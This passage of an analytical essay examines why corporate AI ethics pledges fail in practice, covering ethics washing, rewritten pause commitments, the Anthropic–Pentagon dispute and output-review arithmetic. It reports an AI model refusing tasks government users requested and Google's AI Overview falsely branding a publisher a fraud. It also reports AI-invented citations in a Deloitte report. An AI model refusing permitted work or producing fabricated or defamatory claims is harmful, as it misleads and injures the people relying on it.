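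Company practice has improved in several ways. In studies published before about 2022, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had were often reacting to a public scandal or acting on their own initiative, and some had been told to respond to "public calamities" rather than look for bias. Since 2023, researchers have found companies with dedicated procedures for fairness testing, developers who run the tests out of habit, and specialised staff such as responsible AI engineers and policy analysts. Some companies now check AI tools against risk thresholds before deployment, and a few count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

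Different researchers interviewed different people in each period, so it is risky to infer a trend from the comparison. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, though this is their impression and not a measurement of what their companies did.

Regulation appears to have helped, even before it took effect. Practitioners told researchers that they could get money and staff by pointing to legal risk, especially at companies that already had strong compliance departments. In a survey of 414 people in 43 countries, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, found that familiarity with AI governance initiatives, especially the EU's AI Act, was the best predictor of familiarity with ethics principles. The law may have taught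 people the principles, or people who care about ethics may read more law. In either case, people who know the principles may still not follow them.

The improvements and the failures can coexist because most of the reported progress consists of new roles, tests and documents, while most of the persistent complaints are about time, money and authority. A bank can hire a specialist, buy fairness software and require a form without changing the launch date. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 still saw a large staffing gap between responsible AI and ordinary development.

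### Companies that only use AI

A company that buys its AI has no model to train and may have no engineers to persuade, so its principles have to influence how ordinary employees use it. The Institute of Business Ethics, a British organisation that promotes ethical standards in business, and its partner Acteon interviewed senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology about how their organisations handle generative AI. Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026) summarises the results. Many of the leaders said their organisations put little emphasis on training people to think critically about AI outputs. Some described workplaces where adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly. This is another form of the pressure that a launch date creates.

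Some leaders also admitted that they had no clear way to find out how their employees were using AI. The bank's release committee may have examined the loan assistant carefully, while a loan officer pastes the electrician's accounts into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a summary. The principle that "people remain accountable for our decisions" covers this use, but nobody has taught the officer how to check a summary, and the committee doesn't know the summary exists. The institute describes a tension between approving a technology and holding people accountable for how they use it. An officer could easily assume that the approval of a tool extends to its answers.

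The summary omits the number of interviews and how the leaders were chosen, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than that they are common. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations have an AI governance programme, not far from the 31% of companies that reported some resource for AI governance in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO survey. BSI sells certification to companies that want to show good governance, so it has an interest in a low figure.

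### Ethics washing or defeated intentions?

So far we have assumed that the bank's directors are sincere. Critics of the industry often say instead that companies publish principles to protect their reputation and never intended to act on them. More than 120 studies agree that responsible AI teams lack money, time and authority, but that finding can't show which account is right. A company that doesn't care about ethics would underfund the team, and so would a company that cares but rewards its managers for shipping products.

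The two explanations differ in what they predict elsewhere:

| Situation | If the principles are for show | If incentives defeat sincere aims |
|---|---|---|
| A fix is cheap, and no outsider would notice it | The company doesn't bother | The company makes the fix |
| Someone raises a concern early, before it is costly | It fares no better than a late one | It fares much better |
| A launch slips for an unrelated reason | The ethics check stays shallow | The team uses the time to test properly |
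| The press loses interest in AI ethics | The ethics budget shrinks | The budget follows the company's finances |

The evidence on early concerns favours incentives as the explanation, since the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage. Some of them also tried to make ethics software as easy to use as possible, hoping more teams would adopt it, so they evidently saw effort as an obstacle. On the other side, Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2024 in which organisations adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, and another in which companies followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. The effect of regulation doesn't help decide between the explanations, because a company that cares only about its reputation and profits also fears fines.

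*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) searched 424 articles from OpenAI's website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025, for words such as "ethics", "ethical" and "unethical". Only 16 articles, or 3.8%, contained one, and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most mentions was about a new chief compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". In 2024, OpenAI's articles used "safe" and related words 687 times and "ethics" and related words seven times. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found significant ethics washing.

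The counts don't show that OpenAI engaged in ethics washing, which would probably involve plenty of ethical language. OpenAI used hardly any. Wilfley and colleagues could reply that talk of "safety" now helps OpenAI's reputation as ethical language would, while leaving out questions of justice, such as who loses work because of AI. This is a serious criticism of the company's priorities, but safety talk is washing only if it doesn't affect decisions, and the study contains no evidence about decisions. A company that delayed a dangerous model would still do badly on this measure if it never wrote the word "ethics". Wilfley and colleagues leave the comparison of statements with technical practice to future research.

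More suggestively, they found that OpenAI's research publications were over four times as likely as its web articles to use the vocabulary of ethics (17.2% against 3.8%). Two of the three publications that used it most were written with outside partners. OpenAI's choice of words evidently depends on who is reading and who is writing, but most organisations, including sincere ones, adjust their language to their audience.

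Internal records would be much better evidence. The most useful would show how many launches the reviewers delayed, changed or stopped, what each decision cost, and whether anyone outside the company could have noticed it. A count of projects submitted for review, like the 450 that Microsoft reported, doesn't show this alone. Comparing several years of budgets with press coverage and the company's profits would also help.

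Even with better data, the incentives explanation also wouldn't show why leaders don't reward fairness if they sincerely want it. The leaders who publish the principles also set the launch dates and choose the North Star metric. Competition is part of the reason, because a company that delays alone may lose customers and investors to competitors. Leaders may also not hear about problems in companies where employees fear the consequences of raising them. Several people told Ali and colleagues that raising concerns put their careers at risk, and Dave left a company where he expected to become the whistle-blower without any protection.

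However, ignorance becomes a weaker excuse each year. Researchers were describing these obstacles by 2019, and companies' own ethics staff must have known about them earlier. A chief executive who published a principle in good faith in 2018, learned that the bonus scheme undermined it, and left the scheme unchanged now falls somewhere between the two explanations. Ali and colleagues also take a mixed view. They consider the charge of ethics washing too crude, because people were trying to make the principles work and sometimes succeeded, but they suggest that some companies may have intended those people's jobs to be symbolic.

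*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. These systems exist for an ethical purpose, so a lack of commitment is unlikely to explain why some ethical concerns shaped them while others were narrowed, postponed or dropped. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people's professions and institutions affect which matters they recognise as ethical problems. For example, developers have used certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. One person may treat this overlap as a question of accuracy, and another as a question of whom the police will watch.

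Fourteen interviews in an unusual field can't show how often this happens, and some of the participants worked for businesses with incentives of their own. But it is easy to imagine it happening at the bank. The developer who chose irregular income as a sign of risk thought she was making a technical decision about data. A loan officer who knew how electricians get paid would have seen a question of fairness, but nobody invited one to the meeting. A later launch date and a better bonus scheme would have helped only if they had also led the bank to include someone like that officer in the design work. Authority to stop the launch would be useful whether the directors were cynical or merely under pressure, but it would not have helped until somebody noticed a reason to use it.

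## How companies change or reinterpret their pledges

A principle that survives the pressures inside a company can still lose its force if the company rewrites it or interprets it narrowly. For example, if the bank has promised that "a loan officer approves every refusal" and its officers can't keep up, it could let an officer approve two hundred refusals with one click and still truthfully say that it had kept its promise.

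### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, Google listed AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The principles that replaced the list promise "appropriate human oversight" to keep Google's AI in line with, among other things, "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

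International law allows armies to use most weapons, so Google could now help build a guided missile without contradicting its principles. Compliance with the new text is also much harder to check than compliance with the old pledge, because a critic has to show that the oversight was inappropriate or that the use was unlawful, and the evidence for either may be classified.

Senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika defended the new principles in a post on the company's blog. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on AI that supports national security. This is a reasonable argument for working with the armed forces, but the 2018 principles already allowed military work other than weapons. The argument doesn't explain why Google dropped the weapons pledge instead of narrowing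 it, for example to weapons that choose targets without a person's approval.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also once banned military applications but now seek defence partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the policy required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". In October 2024, Anthropic described this as "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate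 safeguards".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment when it took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A conditional promise to delay survives in an appendix. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The appendix covers three scenarios:

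- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.
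- One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford too. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The appendix leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. The second scenario will rarely apply, because a single careless competitor rules it out. If each of five competitors independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence about all five. The appendix was still in place in July, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

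The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the companies that have weakened or voided such pledges, and that some of the four made them conditional on what competitors do. The table compares the earlier and later promises.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position | Does it depend on competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (weapons) | 2018: will not design or deploy weapons | 2025: "appropriate human oversight", in line with international law | No, though Google cited global competition as a reason |
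| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | 2026: delay only in listed scenarios | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model whose risk stays "critical" despite safeguards | 2025: may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards aren't ready | 2025: its use of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Yes |
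| Meta | 2025: stop developing a model that reaches "critical" risk | 2026: a weaker pledge, in the institute's judgement | Unclear |

OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### The companies' case

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow development alone without help from regulators.

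In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) also said that the capability thresholds it had expected to be clear had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

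A single company may also be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became obvious, but governments have moved slowly.

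The argument about competitors is stronger for companies that are well behind than for the leader. If a company that is well behind stops, the most advanced models keep improving at about the same speed, and one careful developer has dropped out. If the leader stops, its competitors have less to copy and less reason to hurry, so progress probably slows for a while. Anthropic seems to accept this, because it still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, though it decides for itself whether it has one.

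Each developer can also make the same argument about the others. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wait for the other two, none of them pauses, even if all three would prefer a joint pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appears to prefer one. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong.

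A promise to stop if others stop could help the companies out of this trap, and it may be worth more than an unconditional promise that nobody expects them to keep. It works only if the companies can verify each other's conduct. Anthropic's second scenario is roughly such a promise. OpenAI's exception does the opposite by letting OpenAI relax its own requirements when a competitor is careless.

### The critics' case

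A pledge to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. Critics say Anthropic backed out of its pledge before the pledge ever applied. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI developers' safety commitments worthless. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that changing the requirements after setting them has "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

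One of those reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This is harsh, but Anthropic's policy allows something close to it. The company may go ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, partly on the ground that its own models add relatively little to that risk. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must then explicitly approve the decision.

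Many people took Anthropic's old policy as an unbreakable promise, and they had good reason to, although Anthropic could reply that nobody should have. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it accountable. This is one person's recollection, but people may have chosen jobs or supported the company because of assurances like these.

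OpenAI and Google were already racing to build better models in 2023, so a company that promised to pause then should have expected competitors to carry on. The ambiguity of the tests is a better reason for the change than competition, because Anthropic could only have discovered that ambiguity by trying the tests.

Still, the pledge seems to have given some assurance. Anthropic says it developed filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to comply with its own policy. It switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025 and says it did so as a precaution, when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic describes the burden as reasonable, so the pledge seems to have worked when it was moderately hard to keep. Nobody has seen it work when keeping it was much harder, and under the new policy probably nobody will.

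### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Within days of loosening its pause commitment, Anthropic kept a different pledge despite serious consequences for the company. It allowed the US military to use its AI model, Claude, but its contract terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to relax those terms.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), the company complained that the Pentagon's new wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in either. If so, a clause forbidding them would have barely restricted it. But the military could reply that the government, not a supplier, should set limits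 on how it fights.

Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'* that President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering troops. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

Courts have disagreed about whether it was lawful to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reported that Judge Rita Lin ruled in California in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case.

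The appeals court majority in Washington relied on Claude's past behavior as well as the contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing overseas military operation. The court held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

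The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law on supply chain risks doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The California ruling was still in effect, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing another supplier. Voters can hold a government responsible for a war but can't vote out Anthropic, and a product that refuses a task during an operation could get people killed. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors. The same reasons less clearly justify forbidding other companies to use Claude in their work for the military.

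The dispute also complicates Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Google, OpenAI and xAI already had Pentagon contracts, so a refusal by Anthropic would mostly send work to competitors that might be less careful. Anthropic treated this kind of risk as a reason to drop its pledge to pause, but it kept the pledge at issue in the Pentagon dispute despite the same risk. This may be because Anthropic can lose a customer and remain a leading developer, but might not remain one after a long pause.

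### What Anthropic could know about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian city of Minab. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a March New York Times report that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the US responsible, and that the strike was based on outdated targeting data.

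Later accounts of the cause also come from the press. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems didn't share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the targeting platform. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

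Nobody has publicly established what part Claude played, if any. The military chose targets with the help of the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which used Claude among other tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) describes the system as using these tools to generate and rank targets. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest and doesn't directly create targets. Investigators considered whether an AI model was to blame for the error.

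Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Amodei about the strike in an interview for her programme *The Circuit*. The Next Web quotes him as saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He added that Anthropic's principle is that "a human makes the final decision", and that he thought it "was obeyed here". Paul (2026), in *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls*, quotes him as saying that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines".

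Amodei is probably right about the wording of the red lines. Anthropic had ruled out fully autonomous weapons, and a platform that proposes targets for an officer to approve isn't fully autonomous. The pledge had always been this narrow, so he wasn't reinterpreting it. But The Next Web objects that a company can't know whether a human made the decision if it doesn't know how its model was used. Amodei could answer that the military requires a person to approve every strike. That requirement would give him reason to believe that somebody approved this one, but he still wouldn't know how they reached that decision.

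### What "a human makes the final decision" guarantees

If the press reports about Minab are accurate, an officer could have looked at a target based on years-old data, overlooked the warning and approved the strike. That would have satisfied Anthropic's principle, which specifies who decides but not how, so it allows nominal review.

The speed of the campaign makes this a serious concern. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This doesn't prove that anyone rushed, because many people could have reviewed targets in parallel and some of the list probably predated the war. Twenty teams sharing the work equally would each have had nearly half an hour per target. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute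 warned that the human decision could become a "rubber stamp". Anthropic can't tell whether the reviews were rushed, because it has no access to the records.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He told O'Connor that militaries don't get AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

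A supplier that can't see how its customer makes decisions must rely on the customer's promise to follow the clause. It could ask for a stronger clause, such as one requiring the platform to refuse an approval until someone has rechecked any intelligence older than a set age, and to record who approved each target and how long they took. The clause could also let an inspector with security clearance tell the supplier whether the customer had kept to the terms, without revealing operations. The Pentagon would probably object, since it was unwilling to accept even two prohibitions on uses it said it didn't want. If it does, the supplier should say that its contract requires a human decision and that it can't check whether one took place, rather than claim that the principle was obeyed.

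### When is a revision legitimate?

Companies need to be able to revise their pledges as AI changes. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were mostly chatbots. A rule that suited chatbots might be useless or harmful for systems that now act on their own for hours. But a pledge commits a company to very little if the company can change it at any time. Four tests help to distinguish fair revisions from those that are merely convenient for the company.

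1. *Notice.* The company should announce the change early enough for people to object before it takes effect. Anthropic published Version 3.0 on the day it took effect, which its own rules allow. Google also replaced its list without advance notice.
2. *Reasons.* The company should explain what it has learned since it made the pledge. Anthropic does fairly well here, because it described which of its expectations had failed and keeps a public log of changes. Google gave general reasons that didn't address the weapons pledge directly.
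3. *An independent approver.* Someone who doesn't profit from the change should have to agree to it. Anthropic's board approves revisions "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trustees can advise against a change but can't block it. Google named no independent approver.
4. *Timing.* The company should make the change before the pledge binds. Anthropic says it revised its policy before its models reached the higher capability levels, although it also says that some had clearly approached its thresholds. Google's pledge is harder to judge on this test, because a promise never to build weapons binds from the first day. The fairest equivalent would be to apply the new rule only to projects that begin after a notice period.

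A company could pass all four tests and still adopt a worse policy, but the tests would make it hard to rewrite a rule to suit a pending decision. If the bank wanted to replace "a loan officer approves every refusal" with "appropriate human oversight", it would have to tell customers three months ahead, publish the error rates that justified the change, and get the consent of someone outside the lending business. It would also have to keep the old promise to everyone who had already applied, so an officer would still have to read the electrician's file.

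## What happens when nobody checks a model's output

Suppose the bank drops its promise altogether and sends each refusal as soon as the assistant has written it. The electrician then loses the one person who might have noticed that his income is seasonal but steady, and he is wrongly refused.

Without review, the bank also loses a way to spot patterns in the assistant's mistakes. An officer who has corrected the same mistake about seasonal income four times in a month has good reason to suspect that the assistant treats a whole group of customers unfairly, contrary to the bank's published principle. Complaints are a poor substitute for review, because a refused applicant can't see the assistant's reasoning or other applicants' files, and may well assume that the bank was right.

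The bank is still responsible for the letter, but nobody there can properly answer for it, because nobody judged the electrician to be a bad risk. If he rings to ask about it, an officer who has read his file can defend the decision or admit a mistake. Without such an officer, staff can only read out the reason the assistant gave.

### How many faults get through

If a company picks the outputs it checks at random, the number of faulty outputs that get through is

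*N* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *d*),

where *N* is the number of outputs and *e* is the error rate, meaning the fraction of outputs that are faulty. The review share *r* and the detection rate *d* have the same meaning as before.

Take an invented company whose AI produces a million outputs a year, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are faulty. Its staff check 2% of the outputs and catch 60% of the faults among them. Then *r* × *d* is 0.012, so they catch 60 faults and let 4,940 through. Perfect reviewers would do little better, because only about 100 of the faults would ever reach them. If each check takes three minutes, the company's options look like this:

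| Share checked | Hours of work | Faults caught | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 60 | 4,940 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 600 | 4,400 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

Checking every output would take about 30 full-time reviewers, and 2,000 faults would still get through because even attentive reviewers miss some. Catching one fault takes about 17 hours of work in every row, because a reviewer always has the same 0.3% chance of finding a fault in a randomly chosen output. The company could reduce that time by checking outputs that are more likely to be faulty.

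The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of review because it leaves out the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. If the 30 reviewers overturned 0.2% of the 995,000 correct outputs, they would create 1,990 new faults. The total would then be 3,990, not much better than the 5,000 the company started with.

On the other hand, the formula counts only the faults that reviewers correct one by one, and a small sample is much more useful for finding out that something is wrong with the system. Suppose one particular mistake, such as misreading seasonal income, affects one output in 1,000, or 1,000 cases a year. Reviewers who check 2% of outputs would catch about 12 of them, so they would almost certainly notice the problem. Even if the mistake affected only one output in 10,000, they would have a 70% chance of catching at least one case, although a single case might look like an accident.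 If someone then fixes the cause, the remaining cases stop too.

A 2% check does almost nothing for the electrician, who has about a 1% chance of being saved by it, but the bank could learn a good deal from it about how the assistant treats the self-employed. A bank that checks nothing gives up that information as well as the small chance of helping him.

### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers (City AM, *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*). Deloitte delivered its report on 4 July 2025. The firm later admitted that it had used AI in the A$440,000 report (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k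 report*). The report contained three academic references that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

An outsider found the errors. Emails that DEWR released under freedom-of-information law include an enquiry from a journalist who had heard from a "welfare academic" worried about a significant number of mistakes. One questioned reference was to a supposed 2021 book about Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency. On 27 August, the department sent Deloitte a second press enquiry, about court cases that the report cited.

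DEWR published the corrected version of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) on its website in early October, on the Friday before a long weekend. Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. In its note on the report, DEWR described them as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

A reference to a book that doesn't exist is one of the easiest faults to find. If anyone had looked up the references, *d* would have been close to 100% for such faults, so the trouble was almost certainly with *r*. Looking up even 200 references at three minutes each would have taken only ten hours. People at both Deloitte and the department presumably read the report before the department published it, but they could have read the footnotes without checking that the sources existed.

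In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" and that the report missed the firm's own quality standards. Deloitte had evidently turned its values into procedures, but staff didn't apply them to this report. The letter doesn't mention AI or identify the processes, so outsiders can't tell whether nobody was responsible for checking the references or somebody signed them off without looking.

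Deloitte found widespread problems in the welfare system, and it may have been right despite the mistakes in its footnotes. But a reader who finds one invented quotation can't quickly tell which other parts to trust, and the report was meant to give the government an assessment it could rely on.

Deloitte did answer for the result. Its chief executive in Australia, Joanne Gorton, signed the apology, and the firm refunded part of its fee. CFO Dive put the refund at about US$60,000, roughly a fifth of the price.

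Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that firms must review AI output "as if it were prepared by an intern or new hire". This is good advice about how much to check, but it may lead reviewers to miss invented cases and quotations. A manager reviewing an intern's work usually looks for weak reasoning and missed points, and assumes that the court cases it cites exist. Interns rarely invent quotations from judges, partly because they know the consequences.

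### Google's AI Overviews

Deloitte could easily have checked its report, but Google can't have a person read every AI Overview, the summary above its search results, because a model writes each one when someone searches. At three minutes each, a billion summaries would take 50 million hours to read. Google's principles promise "appropriate human oversight", but that evidently doesn't include having a person read each summary before it is shown to users.

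In January 2026, a search for a German publishing house together with the word for "scam" produced an AI overview that presented the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and name changes, and advised people not to pay. These claims were false, because the AI had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies that really were dubious.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the court's reasons: Google's AI words the overviews itself, some of the claims appear in none of the sources, and people harmed by false claims would have no legal remedy if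 the law treated overviews as ordinary search results.

A German court rejected the idea that users were responsible for checking Google's AI overviews, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Google had argued that people could check the results for themselves. That argument is also weak in practice. The overviews include links, but Techdirt cites Pew Research Center research which found that people are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. If, for example, one reader in 20 opened a link and half of those realised that something was wrong, that would undo the damage for 2.5% of readers.

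Even those readers would have struggled, because no linked page connected the publisher with the dubious companies. Someone who followed a link to a warning about one of those companies might take it as confirmation. Readers also have little reason to make the effort, since someone about to order a book can order it elsewhere. The publisher loses the sale and can't see what Google has shown its customers.

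Google's best argument is that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate, as it told the news site The Decoder. That is probably true, and useful summaries help a lot of people. But if 99.9% of a billion overviews were accurate, a million would still be faulty, and a high average doesn't help a publisher named in one of them. Techdirt points out that nobody can make AI responses entirely reliable, so Google might have to withdraw the feature in Germany if higher courts agree with the ruling. The ruling is a preliminary one by a regional court, and Google has announced an appeal.

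Google did have one realistic chance for a person to step in, when the publishers complained. According to the court's account of the facts in LG München I (2026), the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February, according to the publishers, a search still produced much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Some caution was reasonable, because real fraudsters also want warnings about them removed. Still, a person could probably have settled the matter in less than an hour by comparing the overview with its linked sources. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

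The court also observed that an AI's opinion is "the result of an algorithm" and not a conviction anyone has formed. Nobody at Google believed that the publisher was a fraud, so nobody there could have explained why Google had called it one. The court still held the company liable, which gives the publisher a remedy but doesn't require anyone at the company to have understood the statement.

In both cases, outsiders did the checking that the company hadn't done. They could do this because the academic knew the literature and the publishers knew their own business. The electrician is much less able to check, because he doesn't know how the assistant handles irregular income, or even that there is an assistant.

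### A survey of compliance teams

Two cases can't show how often companies skip output review, but a survey by Enhesa gives some idea for compliance teams, whose job is to make sure their company follows the law and its own rules. According to EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026), Enhesa surveyed 273 senior decision-makers in compliance, risk, law, sustainability, and environment, health and safety, all at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees. It found that 40% of teams always or often act on AI-generated guidance about regulations without an expert's review. 56% said they had already suffered a bad outcome linked to unverified or incorrect AI output.

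Enhesa sells information about regulations, and *From legal complexity to clarity* (Rolim, 2025), a presentation by one of its managers, advertises "Human expertise, enhanced by AI", so the company benefits if customers believe that AI without experts is dangerous. The 40% figure could still be right, or even too low, because compliance managers have a reason to understate how often they skip a check.

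The most quoted result is that 37% of teams that skip verification entirely reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of other teams. The EHS Today headline attributes the fines to skipping review. Hodge (2026) is more careful in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, writing only that such teams are nearly three times as likely to report a fine.

The survey can't show that skipping the checks caused the fines. A compliance department with too few people will tend to skip checks, and it will also miss deadlines and overlook new rules, with or without AI. Suppose that 40% of overstretched departments get fined and 10% of well-staffed ones, and that checking AI output makes no difference at all. If nine in ten of the teams that skip verification are overstretched, and only one in ten of the others, the fine rates come out as follows:

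- Teams that skip verification: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%.
- Other teams: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%.

This imaginary example gives exactly Enhesa's figures, even though verification has no effect in it. Staffing would have to differ enormously between the two groups to produce the whole effect, so verification probably does prevent some fines. But other factors could add to the influence of staffing. Companies in heavily regulated industries have more rules to break and more reason to use AI to keep up with them. A fine may also have come first and led a worried company to adopt AI in a hurry.

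The 37% is also less reliable if few teams skipped verification entirely. If only 30 of the 273 did, for example, it would represent 11 teams, and chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 20% to 55%. Better evidence would come from counting only fines for AI mistakes that an expert would have caught.

### Does missing review cause the gap?

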